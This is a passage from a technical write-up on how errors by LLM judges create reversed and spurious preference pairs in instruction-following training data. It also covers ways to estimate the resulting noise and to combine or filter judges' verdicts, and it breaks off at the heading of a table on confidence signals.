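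The judge can also create an order where none exists. If both responses follow the constraint, their labels differ when the judge wrongly flags exactly one of them, with probability 2s(1 − s), or 9.5%. If both violate it, their labels differ when the judge detects exactly one violation, with probability 2t(1 − t), or 45.5%.

The mix of pairs depends on how often responses comply. The table gives expected counts for 100,000 pairs, assuming that models follow 75% of constraints, close to the 74.6% that Wen and colleagues found, and that the two responses in each pair succeed or fail independently.

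| True state | Pairs | Right | Reversed | Spurious | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One follows, one violates | 37,500 | 23,156 | 656 | – | 13,688 |
| Both follow | 56,250 | – | – | 5,344 | 50,906 |
| Both violate | 6,250 | – | – | 2,844 | 3,406 |
| Total | 100,000 | 23,156 | 656 | 8,188 | 68,000 |

The judge orders 32,000 pairs, of which about 72% are right, 2% reversed and 26% spurious. In almost two thirds of the spurious pairs, both responses complied and the judge wrongly failed one, so a low t is not the only danger. If the two rates were swapped, so that s = 0.65 and t = 0.95, the judge would do equally well on pairs in which only one response complied, but 52% of the pairs it ordered would be spurious.

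In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in long conversations, all four candidate judges detected violations more reliably than compliance. The test answers came from models instructed either to satisfy or to violate a constraint, so the violations may have been unusually obvious.

### Pairs with no correct order

The two responses in a spurious pair comply equally well, so the pair has no true order. Spurious pairs therefore do not fit the usual model of label noise, in which each true preference is reversed with a fixed probability ε. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets ε vary from pair to pair, but it also assumes a true preference that is later flipped.

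The algebra leads to the same conclusion. If p is the true probability that the first response wins, flipping changes it to

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p).

For an even pair, p is 0.5, so the result is 0.5 for any ε. Spurious pairs therefore can't be used to estimate ε, and no choice of ε can correct them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead uses a loss with separate states for a flipped pair and a tie.

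Ordinary DPO has no such state. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ideal margin for a pair is β log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p = 0.5, but the DPO loss still pushes the margin toward whichever response is labeled the winner. These pushes would balance at zero if the dataset held the same pair in both orders, but it normally holds the pair once. Over many different pairs, the pushes still partly cancel if the judge picks winners at random. If the winners share a trait, such as length or a confident tone, the pushes add up, as other systematic errors do.

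Chen and colleagues also measured how tied pairs affect training. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they sampled 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which they still labelled with a winner. They built a similar mixture for summaries, where about 15% of the pairs were ties. On all three test sets, training on clear pairs alone produced the best model. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the trained model closer to the reference.

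Stories that comply equally can still differ in quality. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) compared 960 pairs of stories, one written from a complete brief and the other from requirements revealed over several turns. In the 180 pairs with equal compliance scores, automated judges rated the complete-brief stories 0.24 points higher on structure and the multi-turn stories 0.36 points higher on originality, both on a five-point scale. If such differences influence a judge's compliance labels, the judge may sometimes rank the better story first, but the pair then trains the model on structure or originality instead of compliance.

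Spurious pairs also make the commonly quoted noise rate for preference data harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put this rate at 20% to 40%, and they count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise. The 28% in the worked example falls within that range, although only 2% of the ordered pairs are reversed. A developer who set ε to 0.28 would therefore correct for far more reversals than occurred.

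### Several constraints

Longer checklists make reversals more common. Suppose an instruction has five constraints, and the better response follows all of them while the other fails one. With the same judge, ordering by score ranks the two correctly 57.9% of the time, reverses them 7.8% of the time and ties them otherwise. About 12% of the pairs that don't tie are reversed, compared with about 3% for a single constraint when the responses truly differ.

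The extra errors come from the four constraints that both responses follow. In 36.5% of cases, the judge gives the two responses the same label on the fifth constraint, usually because it missed the violation. The order then depends on the other four, and if the judge wrongly marks one of them as violated in one response, that response ranks lower. This mistake is as likely on the better response as on the worse one, so half of the orders it creates are wrong. These wrong orders make up nearly three quarters of all the reversals.

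The next table compares four ways of forming pairs from the same labels. The last column shows how often each rule would order two responses that both follow all five constraints, and any such ordering is spurious.

| Rule | Right | Reversed | Reversed share of ordered pairs | Two fully compliant responses ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 57.9% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 35.9% |
| Scores must differ by at least two constraints | 9.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
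| Winner at least as good on every constraint, better on one | 56.4% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 35.4% |
| Winner must pass every constraint, loser must not | 55.3% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 35.0% |

Requiring a gap of at least two constraints removes about 90% of the spurious orders between compliant responses. It also discards most pairs with a true gap of one, and every such pair it keeps contains at least one wrong label. The rule keeps far more of the pairs with a larger true gap. When the worse response fails three of the five constraints, it keeps 64% of the pairs, and only about 0.2% of those are reversed. The resulting dataset is cleaner but contains few subtle failures.

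Its protection weakens when a pipeline pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. The more candidates such a pipeline compares, the more likely it is to select responses with the judge's largest errors. For safety data, the report's pipeline accepted a gap of one point on a five-point scale, provided the top score exceeded 3. With the illustrative judge, the highest and lowest scores among eight fully compliant responses would differ 87% of the time, and by at least two constraints 17% of the time.

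A very wide gap may not be best for training either. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to choose preference pairs, favours a moderate gap and finds that the level of the scores matters too. With the distribution of gaps held fixed, models trained on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 out of 10 did 9.35 points better overall than those trained on pairs where it scored 6 or less. This is a difficulty for compliance data, because high-scoring responses are also the most likely to comply equally well.

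The strict rule, which requires the winner to do at least as well on every constraint, hardly reduces noise. If the judge misses the worse response's only violation, a single false alarm against the better response is enough to make the worse one win. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning* uses a stricter condition, counting a response as positive only if it passes every check. Even then, if responses independently follow each of five constraints 75% of the time, only 56% of those the illustrative judge marks as perfect follow all five. The paper's pipeline uses programs for these checks, so its error rates may be much lower.

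The argument for such rules is that constraints can conflict. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, consider a preferred response that follows constraints A to D and a rejected one that follows D, E and F. The preferred response has the higher score, but the pair may teach the model not to follow E and F. They therefore reverse E and F in the instruction, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The preferred response then satisfies every constraint, and the gap between the two responses grows from one constraint to five.

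Huang and colleagues argue that the wider gap also makes pairs more robust to evaluation errors. This is plausible for reversals, since one wrong label can no longer change the order. But a false alarm now causes the pipeline to rewrite a constraint that the response follows, so the supposedly perfect response violates the new instruction. With Llama-3.1 8B, the method averaged 67.1 on a system-prompt-following benchmark, compared with 62.5 for DPO. The method also removes conflicts and adjusts the loss to the size of the gap, so the improvement doesn't measure its resistance to wrong labels.

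### When the assumptions fail

Real judges often make related errors on the two responses in a pair. A judge that misreads a constraint may wrongly fail the response that follows it and wrongly pass the one that violates it. If every false alarm coincided with a missed violation, 7% of the ordered pairs with a true difference would be reversed, and if the two errors never coincided, none would be. Both cases are compatible with s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, so auditing labels individually is not enough to determine the reversal rate.

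Shared errors have the opposite effect when both responses comply equally well, because the same mistake on both produces a tie instead of a spurious pair. A judge that never detects a forbidden letter creates neither bad nor useful pairs on that constraint. The order then depends on noise in the verdicts on the remaining constraints.

Average rates can also hide a type of constraint on which most pairs are bad. Suppose half the constraints are easy to judge, with s = 0.99 and t = 0.95, and half are hard, with s = 0.91 and t = 0.35. The averages are still 0.95 and 0.65. With one constraint per pair, 95% of the ordered pairs on easy constraints are right. On hard ones, 46% are right, 8% are reversed and 46% are spurious. Across both types, 75% are right, 3.5% are reversed and 22% are spurious. These figures are close to those in the first example, even though more than half the ordered pairs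 on hard constraints are bad.

As a model improves, its responses truly differ in compliance less often, but the judge's false alarms continue. If the model follows 95% of its constraints instead of 75%, the same judge produces ordered pairs that are 40% right, 1% reversed and 59% spurious. Responses from one model also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes true differences rarer. If a model follows 75% of its constraints but its responses differ only half as often as they would if they were independent, the spurious share rises from 26% to 53%. A developer who trains in several rounds therefore cannot assume that the noise measured in the first round still applies in the last.

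Very hard constraints cause a different problem. The probability that a response marked as followed actually violates the constraint is

(1 − q)(1 − t) / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − t)],

where q is the share of responses that follow it. With the illustrative judge this is 11% at q = 0.75 but 60% at q = 0.2. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics when experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. On problems where two attempts were enough to produce both a pass and a fail, 28% of the passes were false. The share was 49% where this took five to eight attempts. Sampling until a response finally passes thus tends to select the judge's mistakes as preferred responses.

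### Published measurements

Few studies measure these pair errors directly, and developers more often check individual labels. *RECAST* (2025), a dataset of instructions with many constraints, reports that human experts agreed with GPT-4o's filtering of constraints 90.1% of the time. Converting that figure into an error rate for pairs requires s, t and the share of responses that truly differ. The rank correlations Wen and colleagues report are closer to what a developer needs, but they combine ties and reversals in one number.

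In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested directly for spurious preferences. They built 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same requirements, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders, with ties allowed. The last column of the table shows how often the judges chose correctly when one response met one more requirement than the other.

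| Judge | Named a winner | Same response won both times | Same position won both times | Correct with one extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 94% |

All three judges declared a tie whenever the two texts were identical and not blank, so that simple test would not have exposed the problem. The Llama judge mostly chose by position, which becomes random noise if the pipeline shuffles the responses. Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same response both times in 27 pairs, which is more worrying because shuffling does not remove such preferences. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming winners between equal responses, but its success with one extra requirement fell from 94% to 50%, and the misses became ties. The test covers only ten tasks, and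 the judges compared whole responses instead of labelling constraints, so its rates do not apply to checklist pipelines.

Usami and colleagues also tested another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 77 pairs from the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It judged each pair in both orders and chose the reference answer in 91 of 154 comparisons with a neutral prompt and 58 with a strict one. The other comparisons include ties, so their share is not a flip rate. On another set of 102 pairs, they counted ties and wrong choices separately. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the wrong answer in 17% of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 5%. Only 17 of the 102 pairs tested instruction following.

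*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four people relabel 50 grammar-correction training pairs that three judges had ordered unanimously. The people agreed with the judges on 24 pairs (48%), reversed the order of 7 (14%) and reached no consensus on 19 (38%). Pairs without a clear human order again outnumber reversed ones, though a lack of consensus does not prove that the two corrections are equally good. The sample is too small to estimate the flip rate precisely, since 7 reversals among the 31 consensus pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 40%.

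### Estimating the flip rate

The most direct way to estimate ε is to have people relabel a random sample of the final pairs. The developer should draw the sample after applying any minimum gap or other filter, hide the judge's order and shuffle the responses. Annotators should have a "no difference" option and judge compliance separately from general quality, as Singh and colleagues' annotators did when comparing 30 pairs of stories on a five-level scale.

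In the single-constraint example, 300 relabelled pairs would contain about 217 right, 6 reversed and 77 with no difference. Excluding the pairs with no difference gives ε = 6/223, or 2.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. If people had to choose a winner, about half of those 77 pairs would count as errors, raising the estimate to 15%. The developer should therefore report the reversed and "no difference" shares separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from human labels on 10% of each of three sets of 414 to 494 pairs. Its labels record only whether a person chose the first model, so they have no category for equal responses. Each labelled sample also has only 40 to 50 pairs, which would include just one or two reversals at a true rate of 3%.

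Human mistakes can easily exceed the rate that the developer wants to measure. If people independently put a share h of pairs in the wrong order, the observed disagreement is

ε(1 − h) + (1 − ε)h.

With ε = 0.03 and h = 0.10, this is 12.4%, about four times the true rate. A developer who knows h can solve for ε, but a small error in h then causes a large error in the estimate.

Relabelling also gives only an average error rate unless the developer divides the sample. Liang and colleagues argue that unequal error rates for the two labels reduce to a single rate, because swapping the positions of the responses swaps the labels. This is true if the labels differ only in the position of the better response. But a judge that favours long responses will make more mistakes when the shorter one is better. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues measure a judge's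 agreement with people separately for comparisons that a particular model won and those it lost. A developer can divide pairs by length or constraint type in the same way, although each group then needs enough pairs.

The other method is to tune ε. The developer trains models with several values, using a loss that takes ε as a setting, and keeps the value whose model best predicts human labels on held-out pairs. Accuracy is a poor guide to the best value because, as long as ε is below 0.5, random flips change the probability that a response wins but not which response is more likely to win. At ε = 0.12, for example, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.80. A score that penalises misplaced confidence, such as the average negative log-probability of the human labels, is more sensitive to ε.

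Tuning finds a useful setting but does not measure how many pairs are reversed. The best value also depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training, because a loss that discounts its labels regularizes the model even when every label is correct. The held-out labels may be wrong too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a constraint-following item in which the rejected response put the word "aside" in the required fifteenth position, while the preferred response put it fifth. If the held-out set contains only clear preferences, it cannot be used to estimate how many training pairs are spurious. A tuned value of 0.15 could mean that 15% of the pairs are reversed, or that 3% are reversed and a quarter have no correct order. Distinguishing these cases requires relabelling a sample of pairs with a "no difference" option.

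## Combining several judgments

A developer can collect several verdicts on each constraint, either from repeated runs of one judge or from a panel of different models, and combine them before forming pairs. Repeated runs average out sampling noise, the variation between runs of the same judge, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in most runs. A panel can correct it if the other judges don't share the mistake. However, judges share many of their mistakes. In two studies from 2026, panels of nine and ten judges provided only as much information as two to four independent judges would.

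### Repeated votes from one judge

Suppose a judge labels a particular constraint correctly with probability p on each run. The majority of k runs, with k odd, is correct with probability

P_k = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. With p = 0.7, three runs raise the probability to 0.78 and nine raise it to 0.90. With p = 0.3, three runs lower it to 0.22 and nine lower it to 0.10. Voting moves each label towards the judge's most frequent answer, so it helps only where that answer is right.

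### RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested repeated voting on long outputs. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. There are 1,615 items on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 on full records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. The coding criteria come from system prompts, user requests and project rules, so they test compliance directly. Many of the report criteria instead test whether a report contains a particular fact or argument.

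Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a κ of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest. Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the benchmark omits some of the hardest cases in a real pipeline. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges, which Peng and colleagues averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain.

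| Labeller | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges come close to the human scores. On coding runs, the human average combines two very different group scores, 94.8 and 86.2. Both are somewhat inflated because the final labels started from these groups' own answers. Weaker judges trail the best judge by much more on coding runs than on reports. Qwen3.5-9B is 6.6 points behind on reports but 17.8 points behind on coding runs, where the evidence for one criterion may be spread across dozens of steps.

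Peng and colleagues identified two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance. For example, GPT-5.4 marked a rule about combining similar software tests as satisfied because some tests followed it, although others did not. Judges also sometimes add requirements that aren't in the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right safeguard because the report didn't call it "necessary".

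A judge's strictness also depends on the task. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were permissive and Claude was strict. So a developer can't assume that a judge that was strict on one task will catch violations in a new kind of output. Changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix this. An instruction to demand explicit and complete compliance raised the coding score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of gpt-oss-120b by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

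Repeated voting gave modest improvements. The table shows the change in score for six judges on coding runs, relative to a single run.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

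Most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, as it did for GLM-4.6 on IF-RewardBench. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. Peng and colleagues ran these comparisons on a fifth of the benchmark. The coding part of that subset has about 170 items, perhaps 30 of them violations, so one changed verdict on a violation can move the score by a point or more. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the differences between judges.

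The decline of gpt-oss-120b follows from the formula for P_k. Over nine runs, it was right more often than wrong on 80.2% of the coding criteria. On the other 19.8%, which it usually got wrong, more votes removed its occasional correct answers. A single run was right 10.5% of the time on these criteria, the majority of three runs 6.5% and the majority of five 4.4%. The figure for nine votes is necessarily zero, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to group the criteria.

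Checking several criteria in one call can offset the cost of repeated voting, but it can also make judges less accurate. On research reports, it changed the scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding runs, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, and five of the six judges lost between 15 and 35 points. The individual figures are rough, since one judge gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call and lost 15.4 with four. But the losses on coding runs are far larger than any gain from voting. A developer with long outputs and a fixed budget should give each criterion its own call before paying for repeated votes.

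### Majority and any-violation votes

A panel of different models can use the same majority rule, but its effect on s and t depends on their starting values. If three judges have independent errors and equal rates, a majority vote changes a rate of p to 3p² − 2p³. For the illustrative judge with s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, the vote raises s to 0.99 and t to 0.72. But if t is 0.40, the vote lowers it to 0.35, because each judge misses most violations and two that miss a violation outvote one that catches it. Three independent judges with t = 0.25, the value estimated earlier for Llama-3.3-70B, would catch only 16% of violations.

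The alternative is to mark a constraint as violated if any judge flags it. A violation then goes undetected only if all three judges miss it, so t rises to 1 − 0.35³ = 0.96. A followed constraint passes only if all three judges pass it, so s falls to 0.95³ = 0.86. If t started at 0.40, this rule would raise it to 0.78.

The next table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which each pair has one constraint and responses follow it 75% of the time. The last three columns give shares of the pairs in which the labels rank one response above the other.

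| Labels from | s | t | Right pairs per 100,000 | Right | Reversed | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.95 | 0.65 | 23,156 | 72% | 2.1% | 26% |
| Majority of three | 0.99 | 0.72 | 26,739 | 89% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Any of three says "violated" | 0.86 | 0.96 | 30,773 | 68% | 0.5% | 32% |

The any-violation rule has higher balanced accuracy than the majority rule (0.91 compared with 0.86), but it produces a noisier set of pairs than a single judge because its extra false alarms create spurious pairs. If 85% of constraints are followed, only 54% of the violations it reports are real, compared with 95% for the majority rule. It also finds more of the true differences, so it suits a first pass, after which people or a stronger judge recheck each reported violation.

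### Judges that make the same mistakes

All of these gains assume independent errors. Researchers test the assumption by recording each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros over the same items and calculating the correlation ρ between each pair of lists. If k judges each err with probability e and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

[e(1 − e)/k] · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

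For n independent judges it would be e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

**n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The task was natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This doesn't test compliance, but the reference labels are unusually good because 100 people labelled each item. On 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

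The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best judge.

Some of the shared errors may come from doubtful reference labels, since 36 of the 51 items were among the third on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Neither rewording the prompt nor raising the sampling temperature made much difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

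Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference judgments, in which the judge chooses the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2, the average correlation was 0.206. The formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.50, which matches their figure of 3.51 apart from rounding. As a panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so with these correlations even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth about 4.9 independent ones, compared with about 2.6 in Kohli's study.

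A panel can have a high n_eff and still be inaccurate. The table compares four panels that Hossain and colleagues tested on the same 400 pairs. Tied votes count as wrong.

| Panel | Judges | Mean accuracy | Mean ρ | n_eff | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
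| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies had the lowest n_eff but the highest accuracy. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied but did not improve the vote. On a safety dataset where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the frontier models scored 68.0%.

The effective number can also mislead because it averages over easy and hard cases. In an earlier example, half the constraints were easy to judge (t = 0.95) and half were hard (t = 0.35). Suppose three judges all have these rates and err independently within each half. Each has an overall t of 0.65, and their errors on violations correlate at about 0.40, close to Kohli's figure, only because the same constraints are hard for all of them. A majority vote raises t to 0.99 on the easy constraints but lowers it to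 0.28 on the hard ones. The average is 0.64, slightly below a single judge's 0.65, even though n_eff is 1.7. With nine judges, the average would fall to 0.59. The any-violation rule still helps, but it raises t only to 0.86, compared with 0.96 if the judges' errors were fully independent.

### Families and generations

Kohli found only a small benefit from following the usual advice to choose judges from different developers. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced n_eff to 1.93. In Hossain and colleagues' study, frontier judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models.

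Models of the same generation can give almost the same judgments. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked judges to find the first mistake in 57 runs by a coding agent, ten of which had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 runs. The closest pair from different generations, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed in 21, although all four models come from OpenAI. In a panel of the two GPT-6 models and one other judge, the GPT-6 pair would have decided at least 52 of the 57 cases by themselves.

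The agreement between the two GPT-6 models was poor evidence that they were right. Both models reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the steps that judges had marked. For each GPT-6 model, the agent's chance of success did not fall at 30 of the 46 marked steps in failed runs. This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because a step can be a real mistake without affecting the outcome, but it gives little reason to count two matching answers as two pieces of evidence.

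### How much the best compliance judges share

RuVerBench seems to suggest the opposite, but its evidence is a low overlap between judges' errors, which does not mean low correlation because accurate judges have few errors that could coincide. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs, and they conclude that failures depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion.

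Peng and colleagues don't define overlap. It most often means the number of items both judges got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. Suppose each judge errs on a share e = 0.08 of the items, roughly the rate implied by the three judges' scores on reports. If both err on a share x and the overlap is 0.16, then

x / (2e − x) = 0.16, so x = 0.022.

Independent judges would both err on only e² = 0.0064 of the items, which is an overlap of about 4%. The correlation is

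ρ = (x − e²) / [e(1 − e)] = (0.022 − 0.0064) / 0.0736 ≈ 0.21.

The same calculation for coding runs, with an error rate of 13%, gives a correlation of about 0.24. Three such judges would be equivalent to about two independent ones. If overlap instead means the share of one judge's errors that another also makes, the correlation on reports is about 0.09, and three judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. Under either definition, a panel would help more here than in the other studies, though less than the low overlap suggests.

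The remaining gap between 0.21 and the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for frontier judges may come partly from the task and partly from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answered correctly is marked wrong, which makes the judges' errors look correlated. If two judges each err independently on 4% of items and 4% of the labels are also wrong, their apparent correlation is 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran the test on the small models, which err so often that a few bad labels make little difference. For the frontier models, n_eff could therefore be considerably higher than 1.41.

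### Weighted votes

A majority vote treats all judges alike and ignores the difference between s and t. A weighted vote uses both rates to estimate how likely it is that the constraint was followed. If q is the share of constraints that are truly followed, and judge i has rates s_i and t_i, the log-odds that a constraint was followed are

log(q / (1 − q)) + Σ log(s_i / (1 − t_i)) + Σ log((1 − s_i) / t_i),

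where the first sum covers the judges that said "followed" and the second those that said "violated". For the illustrative judge, a "followed" vote adds 1.0 and a "violated" vote subtracts 2.6. A report of a violation counts for more because this judge rarely raises false alarms.

With three such judges, the formula sometimes gives the same answer as the majority and sometimes the same answer as the any-violation rule. If 85% of constraints are followed and one of the three judges reports a violation, the probability that the constraint was followed is still 0.76. If fewer than about 64% are followed, a single report makes a violation more likely than not. The choice of rule therefore depends on how often the model complies, which changes during training. The formula also gives a probability, which some losses can use directly as a soft label.

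The formula requires s_i and t_i, which a developer can measure against human labels. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates them without human labels. It starts by provisionally treating the majority labels as true. It then calculates each judge's error rates against those labels, uses the rates to recalculate the probability of every label, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Judges that often agree with the current estimates gain weight relative to the others.

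This works if the judges' errors are independent given the true label. When two judges are near-duplicates, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable and gives less weight to a third judge that disagrees with them. It also counts their evidence twice. Suppose 85% of constraints are followed, two identical copies of the illustrative judge label a constraint as violated, and a third judge labels it as followed. The probability that the constraint was followed is 0.54 if the copies count as one judge, but 0.08 if they count as two.

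Kohli compared several voting methods on the three inference datasets and on a set of preference pairs from RewardBench. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted to offset correlation | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
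| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Dawid-Skene helped on one dataset and hurt on another. The method meant to offset correlations between judges gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors, but the results don't support so broad a claim. The test of weighting by accuracy was weak because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their votes counted almost equally. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it beat the majority vote on every dataset except MNLI, though it requires enough human labels to identify that judge.

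### Choosing a panel

The first candidate should be the single judge with the best s and t on the developer's own data. A panel is worth using only if it beats that judge, which is much harder than beating the panel's average member. Weak members can outvote a strong one. If one judge has t = 0.80, two others have t = 0.50, and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 65% of violations, compared with 80% for the best judge alone.

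Whether to add repeated votes or another model depends on how the best judge fails. If its labels change often between runs, as those of several small judges did on MCJudgeBench, the developer should try three to five repeated votes. If it gives the same wrong answers every time, adding a model that catches the violations it misses may help. Whether that model comes from a different company matters less. A second version of the same model usually adds little. When Hossain and colleagues added a judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed, the effective number rose by 0.11.

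Human labels from the judge audit can also measure these shared errors. Hossain and colleagues advise developers to label about 100 items and report each judge's accuracy along with ρ and n_eff. In Kohli's data, n_eff became stable after 200 to 300 items. Compliance audits need more because the correlation should be calculated separately for followed and violated constraints. Otherwise, judges can appear to share errors only because violations are harder to judge. With s = 0.95, t = 0.65 and 85% of constraints followed, the errors of two judges that err independently within each group have a correlation of 0.13 when the groups are combined. A random sample of 100 constraints would contain only about 15 violations, too few to measure the correlation between judges' errors on violations.

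An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that make mistakes on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of the 319 pairs that the majority had judged wrongly. They counted only those pairs, so the removal might also have made some correct majorities wrong. A developer can check the overall effect by leaving out each judge, and each group of similar judges, in turn and recalculating s and t on all the labelled constraints. When Kohli left out one judge at a time on MNLI, six of the nine removals made the panel more accurate.

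The developer can use the same labels to choose between majority, any-violation and weighted votes, but should keep some aside for a final check. Otherwise, trying many panels and rules on one small sample will favour a combination that did well by chance. Large panels are rarely worth the cost. In Kohli's study, panels of five judges had, on average, 90% of the effective number of judges in the full panel of nine. The developer should repeat the comparison when a judge's version changes or the trained model starts to write differently, since either can change which errors the judges share.

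## Filtering labels by confidence

A developer can also discard verdicts that look unreliable, or send them to a stronger judge or a person, and train on the rest. This requires a confidence signal, a number that tends to be higher when the judge is right. Filtering usually makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it tends to discard a larger share of violations than of followed constraints, and it doesn't remove the judge's confident mistakes.

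### Six signals

| Signal | Errors it catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
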